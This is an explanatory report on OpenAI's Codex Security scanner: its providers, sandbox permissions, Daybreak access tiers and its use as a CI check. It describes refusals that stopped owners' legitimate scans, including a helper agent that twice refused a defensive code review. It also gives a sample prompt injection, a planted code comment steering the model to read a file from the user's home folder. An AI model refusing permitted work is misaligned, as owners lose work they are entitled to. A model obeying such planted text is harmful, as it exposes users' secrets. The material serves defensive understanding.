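| Provider | Example model | Developer of the model | What still depends on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | The model itself |
| OpenRouter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Updates to the workflow |
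| Fireworks AI | Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | Updates to the workflow |

Bedrock is Amazon's service for running models from several developers. Users sign in with an Amazon account and, OpenAI said in December, don't need a separate OpenAI login. Amazon handles the account, billing and servers, but in the manual's example the weights still belong to OpenAI. OpenAI warns in *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock* that features can differ from those on its own service. Codex's cloud agents, including the one for security, are unavailable through Bedrock.

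OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies. The manual's example sends the code to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival in this market. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that scans with Qwen through Fireworks could later run the same model on another host, or on its own machines if they are powerful enough.

To use the SDK with OpenRouter or Fireworks, programmers enter the provider's web address and the protocol for exchanging messages. In principle, they could instead enter the address of a server in their own building, as long as it uses the same protocol. OpenAI doesn't list this as a supported option, so a team that tried it would have to do its own testing and perhaps change the code.

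The Next Web's phrase "gated engine" was a fair description of the supported product in July. After mid-August, it still applied to OpenAI's models, but models that OpenAI did not gate could also run the published workflow. In September, OpenAI's SDK page still listed Codex Security access as a requirement for running a scan, though it also explained how to set up other providers. A scan that uses a Claude model through OpenRouter provides no OpenAI account to check, so it is hard to see how OpenAI would enforce the requirement.

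Users who switch give up some convenience. According to the August manual, the spending limit works for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, but the manual gives no such assurance for other models there. Users also lose the combination that OpenAI tested, which may matter more, because instructions that work well with one model can work poorly with another. A weaker model might complete every step and every field of the report and still miss the invoice flaw.

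It is unknown how much switching models reduces scan quality. Promptfoo's tool can measure this by running the same scan with different models, providers and reasoning effort levels, then comparing how many known flaws each setup finds, how long it takes and how much it costs. Promptfoo supplies a deliberately vulnerable program for practice but publishes no scores. Its sample comparison covers only OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

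The sample test is also too crude to settle the matter. It searches the titles and summaries of the findings for the names of expected flaws, such as "command injection", and passes a scan that mentions at least half of them. A scan could pass by reporting the right kind of flaw in the wrong file, and a correct finding would count as a miss if the model worded it differently. The test also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that reported every kind of flaw would pass. A serious comparison would use code with known flaws, check the location of each finding, count the false alarms, and repeat every scan several times. OpenAI's documentation gives no results of this kind for other developers' models.

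### Open workflow and open weights

Trilogy AI used OpenAI's release to compare two forms of openness. It had an interest in promoting its own security guide, which combines reusable prompts and data formats with the open-weight model Kimi K3, but the distinction is sound.

| | Open workflow code | Open model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What users can inspect | Instructions, checks and data formats | The model's numbers, and its behaviour in unlimited tests |
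| What they can change | Rules, tools and reports | The model's behaviour, through further training |
| What keeps working if the supplier withdraws | The software, but new scans need a model | The model, on any suitable machine |
| Whether code can stay on the premises | Only if a local model does the reasoning | Yes, on the user's own hardware |
| What is still missing | A model | Instructions and tools for a security scan |

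The published rules can tell a reader a good deal about why a scan rated the invoice flaw "high". The model's weights would help much less, since nobody can read a severity policy from billions of numbers. A bank that doesn't let its source code leave its own systems would get more use from the weights, because it can read OpenAI's workflow but can't use it with a remote model.

Trilogy AI warned in July that a team could keep the workflow code and still lose the ability to scan if its access to OpenAI changed. Since August, such a team has had an alternative to OpenAI, though it would depend on another company's service unless it ran the model itself.

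Repeating an old scan exactly is also harder with a hosted model. The CLI saves each scan's settings, and a programmer can require the original plugin version for a later run, but neither measure preserves the model. If OpenAI retires GPT-5.6 Sol, the same instructions will have to run on a successor, and a difference between the two reports could come from the code, the model, or ordinary variation between runs. With downloaded weights, a team can also keep the model fixed, which rules out the model as a cause.

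Published workflows and downloadable models work best together. A company that ran OpenAI's published workflow with a downloadable model on its own machines would control both. It is still unclear whether any downloadable model can follow the workflow well enough.

### What the scanner can do on the user's machine

The local part of the scan runs with the user's own operating-system permissions, whichever model the user chooses. OpenAI's manual for version 0.1.14 describes a file profile that lets the scan read the local filesystem but write only to its working folders and records folder. The profile therefore limits damage to files more than it protects secrets. While scanning the invoice service, Codex could technically open the programmer's other projects or a text file of passwords.

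OpenAI's rules require the scanner to stay within the paths the user has authorised and not to disclose private data, but the file profile doesn't enforce this for reading. Any text Codex reads and passes to the model also leaves the user's computer.

Sometimes the model needs to do something the profile doesn't allow. Testing the invoice flaw, for example, might require starting a database that writes to a system folder. An ordinary coding agent could stop and ask the programmer, but a Codex Security scan sends the request to an automatic reviewer, which can grant extra permission for that one operation. This lets a long scan continue overnight, but no human sees the request first or is there to notice a strange command.

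OpenAI seems to have relaxed this policy between July and mid-August. Scans saved by older versions still refuse all such requests when rerun, whereas new scans use the automatic reviewer. The August manual says users can restore the refusal by setting the approval policy to "never", but OpenAI's September SDK page says overrides cannot change the approval policy. A team that depends on the stricter setting should test it on its own version. Refusing every request may also leave the model unable to run the program, so that it has to judge a flaw from the code alone.

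The programs that a scan runs can inherit keys and passwords from the terminal session's environment, a set of named values. If the programmer has just used the same terminal to update the invoice service on Amazon's cloud, and the Amazon key is still in the environment, any test that the scanner runs may be able to read the key, even though the scan doesn't need it. Opening a new terminal with only the model's key avoids this problem.

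Together, these permissions explain why OpenAI tells users to scan only code they trust. An attacker could simply hide harmful commands in a build or test script that the scanner runs during validation. An attacker could also use prompt injection, which means writing text that the model may mistake for an instruction. For example, the attacker could add a code comment saying that the tests need a certain file from the user's home folder, and the model might fetch it.

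OpenAI has guarded against some attacks. The CLI ignores any Codex settings in the repository, so an attacker can't loosen the permissions by adding a settings file. In the November copy of the scan skill on mcpservers.org, the agents that review the code must stay offline. Only the parent agent may open a web address, once, and only with the user's explicit permission. The skill's rules are useful, but they depend on the model following them, and prompt injection can make a model break its rules.

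Promptfoo reports that, since SDK version 0.3, the separate command for validating a single finding has run in a read-only sandbox, where the model reads the code but doesn't try to reproduce the flaw. This makes the command safer than a full scan, but the evidence it produces is weaker.

OpenAI also states that the repository, the user's Git program, other configured tools and other scans under the same account are not "separate security principals". A security principal is a party whose rights a system keeps separate from everyone else's. OpenAI treats the code under scan as though it belonged to the user, and does not promise to protect one from the other. This is reasonable for a company checking its own invoice service, but poorly suited to a researcher examining a suspicious package from the internet.

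### What leaves the machine, and what stays

The model's provider receives the instructions, the source code that Codex reads, and the output of the commands Codex runs. By default, the provider is OpenAI, and its API terms apply. With OpenRouter, the code may pass through two companies, OpenRouter and the one that runs the model. A scan restricted to one folder will usually send less, though the model may follow a function call into other files.

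The CLI can also create a ticket for each finding in Linear, a task-tracking service. The tickets contain code excerpts and details of the flaw. By December, users could also track findings in Jira and GitHub and publish some reports to Codex Security's cloud service. Local scans work without the cloud connection.

The results that stay on the machine also need protection. A good report on the invoice flaw shows which number to change in the web address, so until the code is fixed, anyone who reads the report could use it to steal invoices. The CLI requires results to be saved outside the repository, where a programmer is less likely to publish them by accident. On macOS and Linux, it rejects an existing results folder that other users can open. According to Promptfoo, version 0.8 of the SDK also checks the parent folders, because someone who controls one could replace the private folder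 inside it.

The full session logs are easier to overlook and can contain both source code and credentials, although OpenAI filters recognisable passwords and keys out of the live display and the saved summaries of failed scans. The SDK also passes unfiltered events to any program that requests them. A company that forwards all its logs to a shared monitoring system could give hundreds of employees a credential meant for only one programmer.

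For scans of many repositories, OpenAI supplies a configuration for Docker, which runs software in a container with restricted access to the rest of the computer. The container runs without administrator rights, blocks programs from gaining new privileges, and limits the requests they can make to the operating system. The scan can't access the user's home folder unless someone connects it to the container. The container still needs a key for the model, and a GitHub token if the repositories are private, so a hostile test script inside it would still have some secrets to steal, though fewer than it would outside the container.

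## Who may run the scanner

Anyone can install the Codex Security CLI, but running it on OpenAI's models can involve several kinds of permission, which early reports often treated as one. Some of these permissions belong to Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber-defence programme. OpenAI vets people and organisations through Daybreak's Trusted Access for Cyber before letting them do more sensitive security work. Since August 2026 this access has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks such as penetration testing, in which a company has experts try to break into its own systems.

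| Permission | What it unlocks | Who decides | What a user without it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta approval | On paper, the CLI and SDK at launch | OpenAI | Apparently nothing, since scans started anyway |
| ChatGPT login or API key | Scans on OpenAI's own service | Anyone can sign up | The scan doesn't start |
| Workspace permission | The cloud service, for staff of a company or university | The workspace's administrator | No access to the cloud service |
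| Identity check | An individual's application for Blue | OpenAI | No individual Blue access |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models | OpenAI, then the organisation's own administrator | The model may refuse partway through a scan |
| Daybreak Red | Specialised security models, and fewer refusals on the newest general ones | OpenAI, then the organisation's own administrator | No specialised models |

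### Whether the CLI still needs beta approval

In July 2026, OpenAI limited the beta of the CLI and SDK to approved customers and partners. It told forum readers to follow the installation instructions "provided with your access", as if it had already contacted everyone who could take part. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* accepted the restriction as stated, as The Next Web had.

Three people ran scans anyway and posted their logs on Hacker News. In each case, the CLI accepted a stored Codex login and ran for 31 to 53 minutes before failing. Two scans ended with a warning about cybersecurity risk, and the third ended because the code had changed during the scan. None of the error messages referred to the beta. The three users may have had approval without saying so, but Michael, the OpenAI team member answering questions, never suggested that they needed it. OpenAI probably required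 approval as a matter of policy but had no technical check to enforce it.

The approval wouldn't have protected much anyway, because users could also get to the scanner through the plugin. OpenAI's June guide, *Get started with the Codex Security plugin*, takes users from installing Codex to picking a project folder with no approval step. In early September, OpenAI's documentation still referred to developers with access to the beta CLI, but the same page explained how to run the diff-scan skill in CI through the plugin, which installs from a public marketplace.

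OpenAI changed its wording after the launch. By early September, it was describing the package as public on its developer blog, but added that running scans "requires Codex Security access". It didn't explain whether this meant beta approval or the permission that workspace administrators grant. In August, Fras, a security practitioner who had been admitted to the cyber programme, wrote in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that people who want to scan their own code can start with a standard scan in the plugin and apply for more access only if the model's restrictions get in the way.

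The latest documents no longer mention beta approval. The instructions in OpenAI's repository on 2 December tell users to install the CLI, sign in and scan. They reserve Trusted Access for "some cybersecurity requests and protected findings". A late-November product page, OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, attaches no condition to the CLI but describes Blue and Red as approved access. The beta approval requirement seems to have lapsed by December 2026, but these documents don't announce its end, so its formal status is unclear. In practice, someone with a login or an API key can expect a scan to start.

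### Accounts and company administrators

OpenAI's instructions for the CLI don't name a particular ChatGPT plan. For the cloud service, OpenAI listed Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro as eligible plans in November. Access had been harder to get in May, when OpenAI told customers who needed it to contact their account team.

Staff at a company or university may also need an administrator to give them access. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, an administrator has to enable both Codex's cloud features and Codex Security, and can limit them to certain groups. Changing how scans run requires a further permission. OpenAI documents these settings for the cloud service.

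Users with both a ChatGPT login and an API key should check which one a scan uses, because OpenAI attaches Trusted Access to particular accounts, workspaces and API projects. OpenAI explained in September that the SDK uses the API key by default when it finds both. For example, an engineer at the invoice company might have Daybreak Blue through the company's ChatGPT workspace, but also have a key in the terminal from an API project without approval. The scan would use the key and lose the benefit of Blue unless the engineer told the SDK to use the ChatGPT login.

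### Why OpenAI restricts security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated High for cybersecurity. High is the level below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) calls the launch precautionary because OpenAI acted before it had evidence of harm.

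OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the restriction with a sample request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request might come from the code's owner, who wants to repair the flaws, or from a thief who wants to exploit them. To prove that the invoice flaw exists, the scanner signs in as the bakery and downloads the garage's invoice, just as a thief would.

The scanner can't determine from a repository whether someone may scan it. Michael told Hacker News that the CLI doesn't check who owns the code, and such a check would be hard to design, since many people legitimately study software they don't own. OpenAI instead judges the request and, under Trusted Access, the person making it. It trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automated monitors to look for signs of misuse. By April, according to Vaughan, it was also sending some flagged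 requests to an older model. OpenAI warned from the start that these measures could affect legitimate developers while it adjusted them, and presented Trusted Access as a way to reduce that friction for people it had vetted.

The models have become more capable since February, which strengthens the case for caution. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, rates GPT-5.6 Sol, then the CLI's default model, as High but below Critical. It gives the same rating to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws, which an attacker could have combined, in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They also found over 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges in a popular operating system's kernel. OpenAI reported the Chrome flaws to Google, which issued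 a fix, but someone else with the same model could have kept such findings secret.

### What an applicant has to prove

Individuals and organisations apply separately. According to OpenAI, as of late November an individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible ChatGPT plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and text-message codes. The applicant registers two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a physical security key, and then verifies their identity. OpenAI may still refuse an applicant who completes every step. With Advanced Account Security on, a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get back into the account.

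OpenAI has moved the deadline for these security measures more than once. *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in May that individuals using the most capable security models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June. In August, OpenAI announced that every individual Daybreak account would need a hardware key from 1 September. It later gave existing users until 1 October.

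In August, OpenAI admitted that a technical mistake in its verification process had led it to remove Blue access from some individuals. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. At that time, applicants who failed verification couldn't try again or appeal. By late November, they could try again if the verification page offered the option, but OpenAI's support staff still couldn't overturn or explain a decision. Daybreak was also unavailable in some regions.

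OpenAI reviews what kind of security work an organisation does and how the organisation plans to use the models. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Approval covers the organisation's internal work on systems that it owns or has permission to test. A consultancy that wants to use Daybreak for its clients has to join a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the partners. Partners give their customers the results of the work but not access to the models.

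None of these checks establishes that an approved person has the right to scan a particular repository. OpenAI relies on its terms of use, legal declarations and monitoring for that.

### What Blue and Red change

A refusal can come from the screening systems around a model or from the model itself. The screening systems can block, slow or redirect a request before the model has finished. If they let it through, the model may still refuse. Blue relaxes the screening, and Red also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

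OpenAI divided access in a similar way before August, under other names. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for vetted defenders, and a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. People who already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber didn't automatically get access to Red.

OpenAI measured the difference in August with requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue therefore barely changes how often the model itself refuses such requests. These results are weak evidence of how useful Blue is for code scans, though, because the test used only requests that OpenAI meant for Red. OpenAI's announcement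 included no comparable figure for ordinary scans.

Since then, OpenAI has released newer models and kept some of them out of Blue. OpenAI gave these rules at the end of November:

| Model | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
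| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a further approval |

A freelance security researcher with Blue therefore gets no extra help from GPT-6.2 Astra and can't apply for Red. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, it accepted Red applications only from organisations, though it let some individuals keep access as exceptions. Blue still helps with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, so the researcher has to choose between using the newer model and getting fewer refusals.

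Red has extra security requirements. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires staff to log in through their company's single sign-on system. By default, programs that call GPT-6 Cyber must connect from network addresses the company has registered with OpenAI.

After approval, the owner of an organisation's workspace or API account still has to enable Daybreak for chosen people or projects. In the Codex app, the user also has to turn it on before making a request. The cloud service already includes Blue, but OpenAI says this access doesn't extend to the CLI, the plugin or the API. The invoice company might therefore see a finding in the cloud service that the model refuses to explain in a CLI scan of the same code.

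Many users won't need either tier. OpenAI counts threat modelling, secure code review and patching as ordinary uses of its models, and these make up much of a Codex Security scan. It lists checking patches and sorting real vulnerabilities from false ones under the Blue tier, but a scan does some of this work too, especially during validation. This overlap may explain why some scans run normally for a long time before the model refuses or its monitors flag them.

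### Owners who cannot finish their own scans

The most frequent complaint at launch was that the safeguards stopped people from checking their own code. One Hacker News user scanned a small open-source library and waited over 40 minutes before OpenAI's systems flagged the content as a possible cybersecurity risk. The scan used a quarter of the user's weekly allowance. Another user's scan ended the same way after half an hour.

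A third user was reviewing old code that verifies digital signatures, to decide whether it was safe to reuse. One of the main agent's helpers refused to help. The main agent recognised that the refusal was a mistake, replaced the helper and explained that the work was defensive, but the new helper also refused. The user eventually completed part of the review in ordinary Codex, without the security tool.

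A scan that finds a flaw but withholds the details can be worse than no scan, because the owner has paid to learn that a flaw exists but can't fix it. One reader suggested a refund in these cases. Another wanted the CLI to prompt users about Trusted Access before starting, so that nobody would wait half an hour to learn that they needed it.

Michael agreed on Hacker News that the safeguards could be too cautious, and OpenAI acknowledged in its August announcement that they "can also block legitimate defensive work". Michael suggested Trusted Access as a remedy but warned that it "isn't a blanket bypass". *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* objects that Trusted Access is a list of approved users and not a technical fix, but grants that a general model can't distinguish a defender's intentions from an attacker's. If so, better engineering can reduce mistaken refusals but can't eliminate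 them, and OpenAI has to rely partly on knowing who the user is.

The software had improved slightly by September. The SDK could report whether a scan had Trusted Access, and it gave a warning if the scan lacked access or the SDK couldn't tell. The scan could still go ahead and fail later. The logs show that refusals could ruin an ordinary scan in July. Nobody in the thread could say how often this happens, and the logs can't be used to estimate it, because people whose scans finished normally had less reason to post.

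### Small teams and open-source maintainers

A volunteer has to buy a hardware key, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and wait, while a large company can give the application to its security department. One freelancer on Hacker News, who expected the application to be a hassle, described a project that had only about 20 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) but that two or three companies used in production. The lead maintainer of Vim, a widely used text editor, had applied twice through OpenAI's form for open-source projects and received no answer.

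Such delays matter most for open-source software. An attacker usually can't read the invoice company's private code, so the company has an advantage when it scans. Vim's code is public, so its maintainers and attackers can study the same files, and the maintainers gain an advantage only if they have better tools or start earlier.

The form is part of Codex for Open Source, a programme OpenAI announced in March 2026 alongside the research preview. VPNCentral's *OpenAI launches Codex Security to find, validate, and patch software vulnerabilities* reports that the maintainers OpenAI chooses get six months of ChatGPT Pro, API credits and conditional access to Codex Security. This removes much of the cost for them but doesn't help maintainers who never hear back. OpenAI explained in March, in *Codex Security now in research preview*, that it has also scanned open-source repositories itself, which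 can help projects whose maintainers have no access.

On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI hopes recipients will use this support within six months. When it launched Trusted Access in February, it offered $10 million in API credits. The new programme starts in the United States and gives priority to organisations with few security resources, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

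The billion dollars won't all go to maintainers, and OpenAI hasn't said how much they will get. The money also helps with the cost of access more than with getting approved. The application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. That is a lot for a seven-month-old programme, but Codex Security's cloud service alone had already analysed more than 30,000 codebases.

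### Whether the restrictions stop attackers

Some Hacker News readers doubted that the restrictions achieve anything, because other models will do the same work. One advised cancelling the OpenAI subscription and using the open-weight model Kimi K3. Another complained that only Chinese models were free of such restrictions. If a capable model is available without an identity check, criminals can use it while OpenAI's law-abiding customers face refusals.

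OpenAI anticipated part of this argument in February, when it predicted that many models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It concluded that defenders should get its best models first, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. On this view, the restrictions can be temporary and fail to stop some attackers, as long as they give defenders enough time to use the strongest models before attackers can.

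The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far other models lag behind OpenAI's, and whether defenders use that time well. If an open-weight model finds nearly the same flaws, the restrictions mostly inconvenience honest users. If OpenAI's models can find and combine flaws that the others miss, as its work on Chrome suggests they might, delaying attackers by even a few months could protect many people. Neither OpenAI nor its critics in the thread said how many attacks the restrictions had prevented. Prevented attacks would be hard to count, since an attacker who gives up on one model may move to another.

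The answer also depends on the restriction. Limiting the CLI to approved customers could do little to stop an attacker, because the instructions were public and users could soon run them on other companies' models. Restricting GPT-5.6-Cyber is easier to defend, because OpenAI trained it to carry out advanced requests that its general model almost always refuses, and hasn't released the weights. Blue is the harder case because it covers the everyday work of confirming and explaining flaws, where a mistaken refusal does owners the most harm and attackers have the most alternatives. For its own argument to hold, OpenAI must also approve defenders quickly, since a head start doesn't help the maintainers of Vim if it runs out while they are waiting for a reply.

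## Using scans as a check on code changes: thresholds, repeatability and cost

Suppose a programmer at the invoice company has just written its download page and opens a pull request. The company's CI system can run a diff scan, which examines the changed lines and the code they affect.

### One pull request, step by step

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, can run each check on a temporary machine. In a sample workflow by Vaughan, the machine first downloads the repository with its full history. Many CI jobs fetch only the latest commit to save time, but a diff scan also needs the old version to work out what changed. The machine then installs Node.js, the software that runs the CLI, and starts the scan with a command such as:

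```bash
npx @openai/codex-security scan . \
  --fail-on-severity high \
  --max-cost 5 \
  --diff origin/main \
  --head "$PR_COMMIT" \
  --output-dir "$RESULTS"
```

The diff option specifies the old version, here the project's main branch, and the head option specifies the new one. PR_COMMIT stands for the ID of the pull request's latest commit. OpenAI advises teams to use exact commits for both versions when running reviews in CI, because a name such as "main" can refer to different code an hour later.

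The scan also needs an API key. OpenAI's example workflow gives the key only to the scan step, according to *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*. Other steps may run unreviewed code from the pull request, which could steal any key it can access. To prevent such theft, GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that outsiders submit from their own copies of the code. An open-source project therefore can't use this workflow as it stands to scan outsiders' contributions, though those may be the changes it most wants to check.

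By default, a scan only reports what it finds. With the fail-on-severity option, it also fails as a check when a finding reaches a set severity. If that threshold is "high", a high or critical finding fails the check, while a medium one appears in the report but doesn't block the change. The invoice flaw should fail the check if the model rates it correctly, but the model may rate it medium, and so pass the check, if it wrongly treats the page as open only to the company's own staff.

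A flaw can therefore get through even when the scan finds it, if the scan rates it too low. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan finds the invoice flaw 80% of the time and rates it high or critical in 90% of those cases. The check would then block the change in only 72% of scans (0.8 × 0.9).

When a scan finishes, it leaves four files:

- **Manifest:** a description of the scan as a whole.
- **Findings:** the reported flaws, in a structured form that other programs can read.
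- **Coverage:** a record of what the scan reviewed and what it left out.
- **Report:** a readable account for people.

OpenAI produces the readable report and the data files from the same result, so developers reading the report and scripts reading the data should get the same findings. OpenAI's *Export and track security findings* recommends JSON for tools and scripts, and CSV for spreadsheets. CSV files from the desktop app include the team's current decisions about each finding, but those from the CLI, as of August 2026, mark every finding as open.

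The team can also export the findings as SARIF. Vaughan notes that GitHub, GitLab and some code editors accept this format, so the invoice flaw can appear beside alerts from the company's other scanners. The export can include fingerprints of the relevant source lines, which help another tool match the same alert after the surrounding code has moved.

In Vaughan's fuller workflow, the steps that export and upload the SARIF file are set to run even if the scan step fails. Without that setting, GitHub would skip them whenever the scan found something serious enough to fail the check. But the CLI can export only a completed, sealed scan, so an incomplete scan may leave no SARIF file, and the team then has to look for partial results in the job's output.

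### Exit codes and incomplete scans

A program that finishes gives the computer a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success, and CI systems treat any other number as a failure. In August 2026, OpenAI documented five exit codes for the CLI:

| Exit code | What happened | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scan finished, and either no finding reached the threshold or the team had set none | Continue with the usual review |
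| 1 | The scan finished and at least one finding reached the threshold | Read the finding, then repair the code or dismiss the alarm |
| 2 | The scan was incomplete, the input was invalid, or an error occurred | Find the cause and scan again |
| 130 | Someone interrupted the scan | Scan again if the change still needs it |
| 143 | Another program ended the scan, for example because the job ran out of time | Allow more time or narrow the scan |

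If a team sets no threshold, a scan can return exit code 0 even when it reports a critical finding. An incomplete scan returns 2 even without a threshold, so a team that treats its scans as advisory may still see failed checks. To keep those failures from blocking merges, the team has to leave the scan off GitHub's list of required checks.

Vaughan insists that an incomplete scan "must never silently pass a pipeline gate". Suppose a pull request changes 12 files and introduces a flaw in the download page, but the scan's budget runs out after eight files. If the scan hasn't reached that page, it will miss the flaw and report nothing. If incomplete scans could pass, an attacker could pad a pull request with thousands of harmless lines to exhaust the budget before the scanner reached a dangerous change near the end.

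Under the strict rule, an urgent repair may have to wait if OpenAI's service goes down or the model refuses to discuss a flaw. A team that makes the scan a required check should decide in advance who can override an exit code of 2 and what must happen first. For a small change, that could be a security review by a second engineer. The author of the change shouldn't be able to waive the check alone.

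The CLI can also scan code before it reaches CI. Its install-hook command sets up a Git hook that runs a scan on the programmer's machine before each commit and blocks the commit if the scan fails or finds a high-severity flaw. *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI* warns that every commit then has to wait for a scan. Git also lets programmers skip such hooks, so a local hook can give early warning but can't enforce a company's policy.

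### What complete coverage means

In the first versions of the CLI, the coverage file labelled each scan complete, partial or unknown. Vaughan took these labels as an admission that an AI scan can't guarantee an exhaustive analysis. The SDK no longer includes a measure of completeness, but users still have to ask how much of the code a scan examined.

A "complete" scan has covered its chosen scope, but the model may still have missed flaws in the code it read. For example, a scan could follow the call from the download page into get_invoice and miss that neither function checks who owns the invoice. The coverage file would still list both as reviewed.

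A diff scan is also narrow by design. If the email route has had the same flaw for two years, a complete scan of the new download page may never report it. The team needs to scan the whole repository occasionally to find old flaws, and again after any change to the threat model. A new rule about accountants, for example, could turn acceptable code into a flaw without anyone editing it.

### Why two scans of the same code can differ

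OpenAI acknowledged at launch that a scan can give a different result even when its settings haven't changed. Trilogy AI lists six possible causes: the model, its reasoning effort, the state of the repository, the context a user supplies, the way tools run, and sampling. A team can hold the first four fixed but has much less control over the last two.

Sampling is how software picks each token a language model writes, often at random in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens. A small difference early in a scan can change which code the model examines. For example, it might open get_invoice after reading the download page in one run, but open the PDF code first and spend its effort there in another. Tools also add variation. If the test server starts slowly in one run, the model may stop trying to reproduce a flaw that it confirmed easily in the run before.

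Suppose each scan independently has a 0.8 probability of catching the invoice flaw. A single later scan will miss it 20% of the time, even though nobody has changed the code. The probability that three scans all miss it is 0.2³, or 0.008, so the probability that at least one catches it is 0.992.

Suppose the code contains ten such flaws. A scan reports eight of them on average, but it reports all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Two scans agree on any one flaw, by both finding it or both missing it, 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so they produce the same list only about 2% of the time (0.68¹⁰).

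Repeated scans also repeat the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a scan wrongly blocks a harmless change 10% of the time, another invented figure. A team that scans each change three times could combine the results in different ways:

| Rule for blocking a change | Blocks a change with the flaw | Wrongly blocks a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| One scan reports a serious flaw | 80% | 10% |
| Any of three scans reports one | 99.2% | 27.1% |
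| At least two of three scans report the same one | 89.6% | At most 2.8% |

The two-of-three rule improves both figures in this example, but it triples the cost. The improvement also depends on the scans being independent, and, as with deep scans, they aren't. At the opposite extreme from independence, if a model always detected the same 80% of flaws and always missed the rest, repeating the scan would find no more.

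Variation between scans creates another problem when developers can rerun a failed check, which they routinely do because tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. If the programmer thinks the invoice finding is a false alarm and reruns the scan up to three times, the chance that at least one of those scans misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The check then passes and the flaw goes into the product. A team can prevent this by requiring someone to repair or dismiss each serious finding, whatever a later scan reports.

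### Matching findings between scans

To enforce that rule, the team has to know when two reports describe the same flaw. The wording can differ between scans, and line numbers shift when someone adds code higher up in the file, so the CLI matches findings by root cause, the underlying mistake in the code. This can require an extra call to the model, so some matches may be wrong.

OpenAI's compare command then gives each finding one of five labels. Applied to the invoice flaw, they would mean roughly this:

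| Label | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| New | The later scan reports the flaw, and no earlier scan did |
| Persisting | Both scans report it |
| Reopened | The flaw has come back after an earlier comparison counted it as resolved |
| Resolved | The later scan covered the same code and didn't report it |
| Unknown | The later scan can't settle the question, for instance because it was incomplete |

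As a sensible precaution, the CLI marks a missing finding as "resolved" only if the later scan was complete and covered the place where the earlier scan found the flaw. For example, it wouldn't mark the invoice flaw as resolved after a diff scan that covered only the company's login page.

The precaution doesn't help when a complete scan covers the right code but misses the flaw. OpenAI has warned that a finding's absence from a later scan doesn't prove that anyone fixed it, so "resolved" is best read as "no longer reported". With the invented 80% detection rate, an unfixed flaw would go unreported in one later scan out of five. Over three scans of unchanged code, there is about a 13% chance that the flaw is reported, missed and then reported again (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8). The team might see it as new, then resolved, then reopened, and waste time looking for a commit that reintroduced it.

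The regression test that the scanner writes with its patch is better evidence than a scan for an important flaw, because the test usually gives the same result every time.

The CLI stores scan history in a database on the machine that ran the scan, and a temporary GitHub machine disappears after the job. Teams that run scans in CI therefore also need to save that database and restore it for the next job. Otherwise, the scanner will have no earlier findings to compare with and will probably repeat false alarms that developers have already dismissed. The saved copy needs the same protection as the scan reports.

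### When a scan should be able to block a merge

Mitch Ashley, the analyst who said that OpenAI had kept the scanner, wants OpenAI to show that repeated scans of the same code produce sufficiently consistent findings before the scanner is allowed to block merges. He is concerned that if a scan blocks a change one day and approves the identical change the next, developers will learn to rerun the check and ignore the report.

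A good check has to find real flaws and raise few false alarms, and do both reliably. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough, since a scanner that misses the invoice flaw every time is still consistent. But a company can test Ashley's condition on its own code without knowing in advance where the flaws are.

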